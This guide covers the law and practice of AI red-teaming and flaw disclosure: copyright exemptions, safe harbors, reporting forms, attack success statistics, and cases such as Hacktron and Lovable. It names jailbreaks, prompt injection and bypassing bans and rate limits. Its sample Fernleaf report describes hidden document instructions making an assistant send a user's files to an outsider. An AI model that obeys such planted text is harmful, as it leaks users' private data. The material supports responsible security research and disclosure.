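The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. Good-faith security research has had one since 2015, according to Cohen in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked for another exemption to cover research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, a group of academics, and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for security researchers, wanted it to cover research into other harmful outputs too.

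These supporters argued that AI companies hindered researchers with technical barriers, including compulsory accounts, limits on how fast a user can send questions, and filters that block certain requests. Opponents, including software developers, copyright owners and the bodies that license copy protection for DVD and Blu-ray discs, objected that the exemption might cover any television or disc player with AI in it, and that nobody had identified a digital lock that researchers needed to break. In their view, the real obstacle was the companies' terms of use, which the Copyright Office had no power to suspend.

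Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, largely accepted this last point. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she narrowed the request to generative AI that companies run as online services and found that the research probably wouldn't infringe copyright. She still recommended refusing it, because the barriers came from the companies' control of their services and the research was unlikely to involve circumvention. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

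The reasons for the refusal were useful to researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three common methods that, in the Office's view, do not by themselves violate section 1201:

- using jailbreaks or prompt injection to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around limits on the rate of questions

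A researcher threatened with a lawsuit under section 1201 could cite this reading, though a court might reject it. The Center warns that section 1201 probably still bans breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security. Someone who decrypts a model stored in a phone app to test it for bias would therefore run a real risk.

The ruling also does not cover the CFAA. Opening a new account after a ban may count as unauthorised access even if it circumvents no technical protection, especially if the company has told the researcher in writing to stop.

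A new round of exemptions began in June 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes a request to continue the security research exemption. On 28 October the Office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so security researchers will probably keep theirs until October 2030.

The U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the requests for new or wider Section 1201 exemptions into ten classes, and AI research can gain an exemption in this round only if one of them covers it. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence and opponents have until 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later.

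Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, supported the 2024 exemption but acknowledged that researchers could still face liability under the CFAA even if it were granted.

### Terms of service and lost accounts

A researcher can break a contract much more easily. Longpre and Appel note that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of these phrases can deter people from looking for flaws. Some terms also forbid bypassing safety measures, as jailbreaks do. Even using a script to ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times may break the rules on automation, although it may be the only practical way to measure how often a rare bad answer appears.

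A company could sue a researcher for breach of contract, but closing the researcher's account is far easier because it requires no court or proof of loss. The Hacking Policy Council told the Copyright Office that researchers feared suspension without a chance to appeal. Academics added that many researchers need the same accounts for other work. A researcher who tests one company's model for bias might lose access to it for an unrelated project.

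In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Shayne Longpre said that researchers had lost accounts at many companies, and that some worried about their chances of working at those companies later.

Most of this evidence comes from people campaigning for more protection, and none of it establishes how many researchers have abandoned a project out of fear. Many academics publish jailbreaks without apparent trouble. Klyman and colleagues reply that much of this work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies, and that thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. That seems plausible but is hard to test, because there is little record of studies that nobody started.

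### What the safe-harbor proposals ask for

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor. Under the proposal Longpre presented in his talk, companies would voluntarily promise not to sue over good-faith safety research or close accounts because of it. A university or another independent body could vet researchers who wanted access, and anyone who lost an account would get an explanation and a way to appeal.

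Protecting researchers' access matters because a promise not to sue is little use to someone who can no longer log in. It also requires more of the company, which would have to keep serving a user whose activity looks like an attack.

The 34-author 2025 paper that Longpre and Appel summarise ties protection to published rules of engagement, which state what testers may and may not do. A company would not take legal action unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken those rules. This wording favours researchers, who wouldn't have to prove good faith to be protected.

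In return for protection, researchers would have to follow the rules and work through a checklist for good-faith testing. They would file a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policy it violates. For sensitive flaws, a proposed coordination centre would set a period of secrecy before publication, and companies could ask to extend it.

The proposals differ on whether safe harbors should be voluntary. Longpre's talk described a voluntary commitment, but Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, reads the 2025 recommendations as requiring providers to offer safe harbors. Klyman and colleagues report that several companies said they would make no changes until the government required them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer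 of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies on its platform can adopt. It covers testing for unintended outputs and attempts to bypass safeguards, so it protects much of the research that the Justice Department's definition does not clearly cover.

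HackerOne (2026) describes four commitments. An adopting company:

- recognises good-faith AI research as authorised
- refrains from legal action over it
- gives researchers a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service
- supports researchers if someone else makes a claim over authorised research

A company's public authorisation of research also helps protect researchers from prosecution, because liability under the CFAA and the UK's Computer Misuse Act depends on whether the person had permission. A prosecutor can ignore a company's promise not to sue, but would struggle to prove that access was unauthorised when the owner had publicly authorised it.

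The fourth is vaguer, because the announcement doesn't make clear whether "support" means paying for a lawyer or just writing a letter to confirm that the company had allowed the test. The announcement also contains no explicit promise to keep the researcher's account open. The exemption from the terms ought to remove the usual reason for a ban, but an automated system could close the account before anyone at the company realised the user was a researcher.

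HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* addresses some of the ways a company might back out of protecting a researcher. Protection should apply by default, so that it also covers testing done before the researcher submitted a report. The company may not decide by itself that someone acted in bad faith, and it may not withdraw protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne refers them to common practice in security research. It names no arbitrator, so a serious dispute could still end in court.

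#### What the company cannot promise

The safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. This limit is awkward for AI products because so many run on another developer's model. A shop can authorise tests of its own chatbot, but it can't authorise an attack on the servers of the company that supplies the model. It also can't stop a customer from suing if the test exposes their data.

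A company can at least limit what it tells third parties. GitHub, the code-hosting service, promises in its safe harbor not to identify a researcher to a third party without written permission. It may share the substance of a report, but only after the third party agrees not to take legal action against the researcher.

Adopting HackerOne's AI safe harbor doesn't change the scope of a company's bounty programme. The company can still exclude jailbreaks, so a researcher needs to check both the safe harbor and the programme's scope.

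#### Who has adopted it

HackerOne's launch announcement for its AI safe harbor doesn't name any adopters. It lists Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and the UK Ministry of Defence as customers of the platform, which doesn't mean they have adopted the safe harbor. Researchers can tell whether a programme has adopted it from a badge on the programme's page.

Companies may well adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbor more slowly than its older one for conventional security research, because the older one is on by default for new programmes and companies have to opt in to the AI one.

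OpenAI runs its public bounties on Bugcrowd, a rival of HackerOne, and sets its own terms. It also selects and commissions outside testers through a private network. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers testing done "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Researchers must do no more than is necessary to prove the vulnerability exists, and must not tell anyone else about it without notice from Anthropic. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Because the policy is written around vulnerabilities, it doesn't clearly cover a study of biased answers.

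### Would attackers claim the protection?

Companies have reason to fear that an attacker who gets caught will claim to be a researcher, because the early stages of a test and an attack can look identical in their logs. HackerOne's approach makes it harder to tell the two apart. It protects researchers before they file a report, so anyone caught halfway through can say they were going to file one.

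Supporters reply that a safe harbor protects only people who follow strict rules. Someone who copies customer records to sell them, or demands money to keep quiet, has broken those rules even if they call themselves a researcher. The company can still block and investigate suspicious traffic. It gives up only the option of suing someone who turns out to have acted in good faith.

Klyman and colleagues go further and argue that more safety testing adds no safety risk, since foreign adversaries will look for the same flaws anyway. This claim is too strong, because a well-meaning tester could extract instructions for making a weapon and store them carelessly, and some flaws would have stayed hidden longer without the extra testing. But a promise not to sue is unlikely to make much difference to determined criminals, since they already ignore the terms of service.

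The companies' concern is a stronger argument against protecting researchers' accounts from suspension. If a model is giving a stranger dangerous information, the company needs to be able to block that person immediately. Vetting researchers in advance would help, but it favours those with university backing, and the proposals are partly meant to help researchers without it.

### Material that is illegal to possess

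No safe harbor can protect a researcher whose test produces sexual images of children, because a company cannot waive the criminal law.

In the UK, the Protection of Children Act 1978 bans making as well as sharing indecent images of children, including computer-generated images that look like photographs. A researcher who gets a model to generate one may commit the offence as soon as the test succeeds. US federal law requires that the person knew what the material was, but someone who set out to produce it could hardly deny knowing. US law also offers a narrow defence to a possession charge for anyone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. That might help a person who came across an image by accident, but a research project can't rely on it.

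The Hacking Policy Council told the Copyright Office that AI testers need to look for synthetic child abuse material. Its proposed exemption would have allowed testers to circumvent access controls but would not have changed the law on the images.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise particular organisations to test whether AI models can produce child abuse images. These could include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such images. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It would not protect independent researchers who lack authorisation.

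Someone who encounters such an image during other testing should stop and not save or forward it, even as evidence for the company. The Internet Watch Foundation takes reports from the public in the UK, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children takes them in the US.

### The same test with and without a safe harbor

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a mortgage lender's chatbot treats people differently based on their names. She writes a script that asks each of 1,000 questions twice, changing only the name. The lender's terms forbid automated use, and the chatbot runs on another company's model. The table shows the legal risks of this hypothetical test under US law, first without any safe harbor and then assuming the lender has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor and included the chatbot in its scope.

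| What happens | Without a safe harbor | With the lender's safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| The script sends 2,000 questions | She has broken the terms. The lender can close her account or sue, though a criminal charge is unlikely | The lender has authorised good-faith testing and promised not to sue |
| The lender closes her account and she opens another | Probably no violation of section 1201, but a possible one of the CFAA. The Justice Department's policy may not help, since bias isn't a security flaw | She has a good argument that she still had permission, but a written order to stop would weaken it |
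| The chatbot reveals another customer's income | She may have gained unauthorised access to data, even if by accident | The lender's promise should hold if she stops and reports it, but not if she collects more records |
| The model's supplier objects to her test | The supplier can act against her if it has grounds | The supplier has promised nothing, but the lender has promised to support her |

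The safe harbor matters most for the first step, which is her entire planned experiment. Without it, she depends on the lender's goodwill to do something as harmless as asking about mortgages 2,000 times.

The safe harbor helps less once the test goes wrong. If the lender closes the researcher's account, she would do better to write and ask for access than to open a second one, even with the safe harbor badge on the lender's page. Before running her script, she could also ask the lender whether the exemption from its terms covers automated questions and whether its supplier has agreed to the test.

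## What must a report show?

A report has to give the company's reviewer enough detail to repeat the test and understand why the result matters, because the reviewer wasn't there when the researcher found the flaw.

### What the reviewer needs

The researcher should first identify the product, the model, its version and how they accessed it. The same model can behave differently on its maker's website and inside another company's product, because each may add its own hidden instructions and filters. Some developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted also asked for the reporter's country, since their legal duties can depend on it.

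A report should give the date and time of each test because a company can change a model without changing its name. A session identifier, a code for one conversation, may let the company find the exchange in its logs. The researcher should also list the settings, such as whether memory was on, whether the assistant could browse the web, and which other services it could reach. For tests through a programming interface, they should include the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary.

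The transcript should start with the first message and include any files the model read. A screenshot of the last answer can hide that the user spent the previous ten messages asking for it. Text is better than a screenshot because a reviewer can copy it into a new session. It also helps to say what the product should have done instead. Some academics suggested that Longpre and colleagues add a field for this to their form.

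The report should name the policy that the behaviour breaches. If the company hasn't published a rule against the behaviour, the researcher can state the unwritten expectation it violates. In a sample report about copying part of a model's internal data, Longpre and colleagues write that the attack violates an "implicit expectation" that such details stay private. They renamed the report field for this from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the first label seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong.

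The researcher should say who could be harmed and how, and distinguish harm that has already happened from harm that might still happen. The number of people affected can matter as much as the harm to each one. For example, flattery from a chatbot may look trivial in one conversation but do serious damage across millions of them, so Longpre and colleagues ask separately about severity for individuals and for society.

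The report should also say whether the finding is already public and who else has received it.

Outsiders often can't say why a flaw exists, because they usually can't see the training data or the hidden instructions. It is safer to label any explanation as a guess, since a confident wrong one may send the report to the wrong team. A suggested fix is still worth including, because OpenAI's top safety reward goes to reports with clear recommended steps, according to SecurityWeek.

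### The FLARE-AI form

FLARE-AI, the common reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, collects most of this information. It opens with three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question stops the normal submission and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact.

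The other two answers sort the report into one of four types: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. They also determine which questions come next, so someone reporting bad medical advice that involves no attacker doesn't have to answer questions about an attacker's methods.

The form has six required fields:

- an identifier for the reporter
- the system
- the type of flaw
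- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the date and time

The paper is inconsistent about the first of these, because it also says that contact details are optional and that people can create a report anonymously.

The form can have up to 30 fields, counting optional ones such as steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how often it appears, session identifiers, evidence files and plans for publication. Making these optional keeps the form short for an ordinary user who has seen something alarming but doesn't know how to reproduce it. But someone can complete every required field and still send a report that no reviewer can act on, so a researcher should treat the steps to reproduce as compulsory.

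The finished report is a JSON file or an extended version called JSON-LD. Each piece of information has a label, so a program can pick out the model's name or convert the report into the layout that a coordinator such as CERT/CC uses. When the reporter names a model, FLARE-AI suggests its developer and other suitable recipients. The reporter can send the same report to all the recipients they choose, or download the file and send it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its server, which is sensible because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

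There is still little evidence that the form works. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The security researchers among them used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. They complained that some terms were ambiguous and that they couldn't answer "unknown", and the designers fixed both problems. The sessions didn't measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, which the paper leaves to future research.

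Several organisations had committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI when the paper appeared in 2026. Longpre and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and MITRE among those they worked with, but do not say how many real reports any of them has received through it. For now, a researcher may do best to use FLARE-AI as a checklist and also send the resulting report through the company's own channel.

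### Attacks that work only sometimes

Suppose a researcher runs an attack 20 times and it succeeds 14 times. The observed success rate is 70%, above the 50% that OpenAI requires for hijacked agents, but 20 runs is a small sample and the true rate could easily be lower.

A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If many researchers each calculated a 95% interval from their own tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for this because it behaves sensibly with small samples. Its two ends are:

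(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the top of the fraction is 0.796 ± 0.223 and the bottom is 1.192, so the interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
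| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |

Fourteen successes in 20 runs don't establish a true success rate above 50%, because the confidence interval includes 50%. An attack that works half the time would succeed at least 14 times in about 6% of such tests. Thirty-five successes in 50 runs give the same observed rate, but the whole interval lies above 50%. An attack that works half the time would do at least that well in only about 0.3% of 50-run tests.

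The last row matters when a reviewer can't reproduce a flaw. Even after 20 failures, the attack might still work one time in ten.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent and test the same thing. Twenty attempts in one conversation aren't independent, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next. Each run should start in a new session with memory switched off, and the researcher should finish the series quickly, because the company may change the model.

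#### Why the choice of trials matters

Even a correctly calculated success rate is misleading if the researcher chooses which runs to count after seeing the results. If a researcher tries ten wordings of an attack ten times each, and every wording has a true success rate of 30%, there is about an 80% chance that at least one wording will succeed five or more times and so appear to reach 50%. If the researcher reports only that wording, a reviewer who tests it will probably get a much lower rate and may suspect exaggeration.

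The researcher may have done this innocently, since people find these attacks by trying different wordings. To correct for it, the researcher can use the first round only to pick a wording, then test that wording in a new series of runs. The researcher should count every run in the new series, including the failures, and report how many other wordings they tried first.

Researchers can also overstate a success rate by stopping as soon as the numbers look good, because the rate goes up and down during a test. They should fix the number of runs in advance. They should define success in advance too, because after many refusals it's tempting to count a partial answer.

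Asking this much of outsiders has some precedent. Longpre and colleagues report that participants at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the hacker conference DEF CON, prepared statistically valid reports of flaws and that an independent panel settled disputes.

### Proving impact without causing harm

A reviewer may accept that an attack works and still ask what damage it could do. A researcher must not steal customer records to answer that question, even though they would be the most convincing evidence.

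Researchers can usually prove that an AI product leaks private data between accounts by using two test accounts of their own, which puts nobody else's data at risk. One account serves as the attacker's and the other as the victim's. In the victim's account, the researcher stores an invented file containing a long random code that appears nowhere else. If the code then turns up in the attacker's account, private data has moved between the two, because the model can't plausibly have invented the code.

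The same approach works for products that act on a user's behalf. If an attacker can hijack an agent into sending an email, a demonstration is just as convincing when the email goes to the researcher's own address. If the flaw is that a product gives dangerous answers, the researcher can usually redact the harmful details and offer to send them through a secure channel.

Sometimes a company says in advance what proof it wants. In *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, Willison pointed to an example in OpenAI's rules from 2024 for a feature that lets ChatGPT run code inside a sandbox, an area sealed off from the rest of the system. Researchers who thought they had run code outside the sandbox had to include the output of one harmless command that identifies the machine. The rules also showed the output to expect inside the sandbox, so researchers could check their finding before reporting it. This kind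 of rule helps both sides because researchers can be believed without opening anyone's files.

If a test unexpectedly exposes a real person's data, the researcher should stop as soon as the flaw is proven. One record is enough to show that a database is open, and retrieving more would expose other people without strengthening the evidence. The researcher can describe the kind of data that appeared without reproducing it in the report.

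Running an attack 50 times to measure its success rate is compatible with stopping at the first proof only if all the repeated runs use the researcher's own accounts and invented data. When a flaw can't be tested that way, it is better to report a single success and let the company measure the rate.

### Did Hacktron go too far?

On 25 July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a security company, gained access to OpenAI's internal code through a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's community forum and a mistake in its sign-in system. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini (2026) describe the episode in *Hacking OpenAI*, a post on Hacktron's blog.

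In *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, a member of the team told CBS News that they could have used their access to read some forum users' ChatGPT conversations. Some of those users were OpenAI employees who had connected their accounts to other services.

To prove what they could reach, the researchers used an employee's account with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to open a pull request in the company's main internal repository. A pull request is a proposed code change that normally takes effect only if someone accepts it. The team called its proposal harmless and said it had chosen this method to avoid learning anything sensitive. It was a clever proof because OpenAI could find the request in its own system, and the team didn't need to publish or copy any code.

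The order of events is less flattering. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* has the team making the pull request before it reported the flaws, and repeats the researchers' statement that they stopped immediately after gaining access. The team's own timeline is different:

| Time on 25 July (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The team gains control of the forum |
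| 08:00–10:00 | It confirms that the flaw affects other OpenAI products and reports it through Bugcrowd |
| 13:30–15:30 | It enters employee accounts, opens the pull request, updates its report and stops testing |
| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms a fix |

The timeline is probably the more reliable version, since the researchers had no reason to invent a detail that makes them look worse. According to the timeline, they entered employees' accounts several hours after their first report, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI had asked them to continue.

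It is also somewhat unclear what the team read. The team told the press that it had not studied or downloaded OpenAI's source code. C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude*, a report from an Argentine news channel, adds that OpenAI's later review found limited reads of metadata and commits (records of past changes). The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because opening a pull request could well involve such reads. But they show why researchers should keep a full log and avoid promising that they saw nothing.

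In the team's defense, a report about a forum can sound minor. A pull request inside OpenAI's own repository left no doubt about the severity and might have persuaded the company to act faster. OpenAI confirmed the fix about seven hours after the last test, but it had already had the first report for several hours by then, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the extra proof sped up the fix.

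There is a stronger case against using the account of somebody who hadn't agreed to take part. The researchers could have signed in to the forum with their own account, connected it to their own repository, and shown that control of the forum gave them access to both. OpenAI could then have checked which employees were exposed. This would have been less dramatic, but it would still have proved the flaw.

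The first step was also outside the rules. When OpenAI paid the team $6,500 on 1 September, it said that its bounty explicitly excluded testing the forum, which another company, Discourse, hosts. It said the award was for the finding on OpenAI's side and did not cover the actions against Discourse. Similarly, OpenAI's safety programme requires anyone testing certain connections to outside tools to follow the terms of the companies that run them.

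Hacktron went too far by the standard in Anthropic's disclosure policy, which is to do no more than is necessary to prove that a vulnerability exists. The team was careful about what it took, but less so about where it went. OpenAI doesn't seem to have held this against the researchers. It thanked them publicly and, according to *Partnering with OpenAI*, a statement by Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, has since agreed to work with Hacktron on testing its connections with outside services. Another researcher who did the same couldn't count on such a friendly response, particularly from the owner of the forum software.

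### A weak report and a stronger one

Fernleaf is an invented online document service with an AI assistant. Someone sends it this report:

> Your AI leaks private files!! I hid a message in a document and it sent me someone's data. This works almost every time. I've attached a screenshot. This is critical, so please pay me before I have to tell people.

The flaw may be real and serious, but the reviewer can't tell which version of the assistant it affects, whose data the researcher obtained, or what "almost every time" means. The last sentence also reads like a threat. The same finding could look like this:

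> **A shared document can make the Fernleaf assistant send a user's other files to an outsider.** I tested the assistant in the Fernleaf web app, version 3.2, from the UK on 4 May 2026 between 09:10 and 13:40 UTC. I used a paid account with memory off and all other settings at their defaults. The full transcripts, session identifiers and test document are attached. When a user asks for a summary of a document containing hidden instructions, the assistant sends the contents of another file to an outside address, but the user sees only a normal summary. The assistant should treat the hidden text as part of the document and not act on it. I own both accounts and the outside address. The file contained only a random code, which arrived at the address unchanged. I have not accessed anyone else's data, and I don't know whether anyone has used this flaw. After choosing the wording, I ran a planned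 series of 50 new sessions. The code arrived in 35 of them (70%, 95% Wilson interval 56% to 81%) and in none of 50 further sessions using the same document without the hidden instructions. I had tried six other wordings first and have attached those results. Anyone who can share a document with a Fernleaf user could use this flaw to get that user's private files. This breaches your published rule that files stay private unless their owner shares them. Asking the user to approve every message to an outside address might reduce the risk. I have told nobody else. I would like to publish after you have fixed the flaw, or on 2 August 2026 if that comes first, and I'm happy to test a fix before then.

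## Why do companies reject or ignore valid reports?

A company can lose a report before anyone reads it. A reviewer may be working from old instructions, be unable to confirm what the researcher saw, or believe the product is working as intended. Sometimes the company and the researcher agree on the facts and disagree only about whether they matter.

Companies rarely publish the reports they reject, so most of what outsiders know about mistaken rejections comes from researchers who were frustrated enough to go public. Outsiders can learn from these cases how such mistakes happen, but not much about how often they happen.

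### Outdated instructions at Lovable

Lovable is a Swedish company whose AI product builds websites and apps from plain-language descriptions that customers type into a chat. These chats may also contain error messages, business plans and passwords. On 20 April 2026 a researcher who posts on X as weezerOSINT announced that anyone with a free account could read other customers' chats and source code.

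According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, this took as few as five requests to Lovable's programming interface, and some of the code contained login details for a project's database. One exposed project belonged to Connected Women in AI, a Danish non-profit. The project's data included people's names, job titles and customer numbers from a payment system.

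weezerOSINT had reported the problem on 3 March through Lovable's programme on HackerOne, which can also supply the reviewers who do the triage. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* describes how this works at GitLab, another software company: HackerOne's reviewers assess a report and then pass it to GitLab's own security staff, who check it again. At Lovable, by the company's account, the reports never got past the outside reviewers.

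In *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), Lovable blames the instructions it had given those reviewers. Chats in "public" projects were originally visible to other users by design. Lovable closed off that access in March 2025 but didn't update the internal documentation it shared with HackerOne. In February 2026, a change to its servers accidentally made the chats and code visible again. The reviewers closed the reports because their instructions still described this behaviour as intended.

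The instructions had been wrong for about eleven months by then. Nobody had much reason to notice while the chats were hidden, because nobody was reporting them.

Lovable says that several researchers reported the same problem, the first on 22 February, nine days before weezerOSINT. The company shipped a fix within two hours of the public post. The fix was evidently easy, but it came 57 days after the first report because nobody who could make it knew it was needed.

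When weezerOSINT reported the flaw again, a reviewer closed the new report as a duplicate, although several reports of one flaw ought to have made the reviewers suspicious. Closing duplicates is generally sensible because it stops a company from investigating and paying for the same flaw twice. But if the first reviewer makes a mistake, that mistake carries over to every later report.

#### Two versions of what Lovable knew

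weezerOSINT tells a less forgiving story. In posts quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, the researcher said that Lovable had marked the March report as triaged, added ownership checks for new projects, and left the existing ones exposed. If that is right, Lovable's own engineers knew about the flaw for weeks.

The researcher compared two projects by the same developer. A stranger couldn't see the code of the one created in April 2026 but could access everything in the older one. But Lovable had made all new projects private by default in November 2025. That change would produce the same result even if nobody at the company had read the report, so the comparison is inconclusive.

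HackerOne could help settle this, but it declined to comment during an internal review, according to the Russian security magazine Xakep in *В Lovable нашли баг, дающий доступ к чужим чатам* (2026). That leaves Lovable's account as the only detailed one of what happened during triage. One point in its favour is that Lovable blamed HackerOne on 20 April but took most of that blame back two days later, which it had no obvious reason to do unless the documentation really was at fault.

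Lovable says it is retraining the reviewers and having its own staff recheck all the closed reports. It also plans to update the triage instructions whenever a product change affects access to data. This would address the cause of the problem, provided someone correctly identifies which changes affect access. The February change was an accident, so an automatic test of whether users can read strangers' chats would probably help too.

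If a new report makes GitLab's staff realise they wrongly closed an earlier one, the company's rule is to reopen the earlier report and also pay the second researcher. That payment is $100 for a minor flaw and equals GitLab's initial bounty for a more serious one. This gives researchers a reason to report a flaw even if they suspect someone else already has.

### When a company calls the behaviour intended

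Before Lovable blamed documentation, it said that it "did not suffer a data breach" and that the data was intentionally visible, according to The Next Web. Seven of the companies in the study by Piao and colleagues gave a similar reason for excluding AI flaws, so that reason is worth testing.

Lovable compared its public projects to those on GitHub, where anyone can read a public project's code. Programmers would find that comparison natural, but many of Lovable's customers aren't programmers. Lovable later wrote that many of them took "public" to mean only that their finished app was on the web.

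Lovable stressed that customers could set their projects to private, but Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach* points out that this option was not always available to everyone. Free projects were once public by default, and making them private required a paid plan. In May 2025 Lovable stopped letting enterprise customers create public projects, about six months before it made private the default for everyone else. It seems to have recognised by May that the public setting was risky, at least for its largest customers.

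The explanation was also out of date. Until March 2025, Lovable had intended the chats to be visible, but it then deliberately hid them. A reviewer in 2026 who relied on the instructions would still have concluded that Lovable wanted the chats to be visible.

The report would have described a flaw even if Lovable had never changed its mind, because customers reasonably expected strangers not to read their chats, and a breach of an implicit policy counts as a flaw. Behaviour that the maker intended can still be unsafe.

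Who can fix a flaw depends on whether it was intended. An engineer can quickly reverse an accidental change, but changing a deliberate feature usually requires agreement from the people who run the product. A security reviewer can't overrule them and may close the report for that reason alone. It would be better for the reviewer to pass the report on as a design complaint and tell the researcher.

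#### Blaming the customer's settings

Lovable had already used a related argument about the apps its customers build. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, an employee of Lovable's rival Replit, noticed that a badly configured database on a site made with Lovable exposed the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer told Lovable's chief executive and says the company replied that there was no issue (Albergotti, 2025, *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*). Palmer and a colleague then scanned 1,645 apps made with Lovable and found that 170 of them, about 10%, let anyone read information about their users.

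Lovable connects its customers' apps to databases run by Supabase, a separate company, and each app needs rules for who can read what data. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in one app that Lovable had featured on its site. He reported them to Lovable support, which closed his ticket without an answer, according to The Next Web. When the press asked, a spokesperson said that every project comes with a free security scan and that acting on the results is up to the developer (TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users*).

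This answer is weaker from Lovable than from an ordinary web host, which could reasonably say that it only rents out servers and can't be responsible for every mistake in its customers' code. Lovable's product writes the code, and many people use it because they couldn't write or check the code themselves. The scan may not have helped them much. Palmer complained in 2025 that it checked only whether an access rule existed, not whether the rule worked (quoted in Tangermann, *Companies Are Discovering a Grim Problem With "Vibe Coding"*).

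A later, much larger scan also makes it harder to blame individual customers. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that Crissy Field, a German security firm, examined 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase and found that 24,664 of them (71%) returned records to a visitor who hadn't logged in. That figure overstates the problem, because some of the databases hold information meant to be public, such as a restaurant's menu. But email addresses were readable on 7,403 sites. When thousands of customers make the same mistake, it makes sense to look first at the tool they all used. Lovable replied that the problem affects Supabase users more widely. That may be true, but Lovable could still generate safer settings.

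Lovable's founder, Anton Osika, answered the 2025 criticism by accusing Replit's chief executive of jealousy. A competitor certainly has a motive to look for flaws in Lovable's product and publicize them, but that motive doesn't affect whether a stranger can open the database, which anyone could check.

### A leak that looked like an invention

A reviewer can also reject a valid report because the evidence looks as if the model made it up. Adam Uzonyi, who runs a programming school, was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes when it gave him detailed information that hadn't come from his account or files, apparently including another person's medical details. He reported this to OpenAI through Bugcrowd and describes what happened in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026).

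The reviewer closed Uzonyi's first report as not reproducible, saying it lacked the information needed to repeat the result, and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi sent a related report insisting that the data was real, and the platform flagged it as a duplicate. He then sent a third, with "URGENT" in the title. Eventually OpenAI and Bugcrowd reopened the report because a broader internal review had confirmed a technical problem that occurred "only in narrow conditions". The report received the top priority rating, P1, and a $2,000 bounty.

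It is easy to overstate what OpenAI accepted, and Uzonyi's own write-up does so in places. The table separates the claims.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT produced unexpected output that appeared sensitive and unrelated to the conversation | OpenAI acknowledged it |
| A technical problem lay behind the report | OpenAI confirmed it and says it has fixed it |
| The information was real and belonged to another user | OpenAI did not confirm it |
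| The information included personal or health data | OpenAI did not confirm it |
| The fault lay in shared temporary storage or in the retrieval of uploaded files | Uzonyi's two guesses |

According to the write-up's abstract, OpenAI confirmed that the data was another user's, but according to a later sentence, OpenAI did not confirm this. The later sentence is safer to rely on because it fits the messages from OpenAI that Uzonyi describes. The abstract may be left over from an earlier draft, since the text still carries a notice that OpenAI hasn't approved its publication, although Bugcrowd now shows the report as disclosed. The P1 rating doesn't resolve the matter because it reflects how serious the flaw could be, and OpenAI might well have paid for a dangerous flaw without finding that anyone's data had reached another user.

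#### Why repeating the prompt proves little

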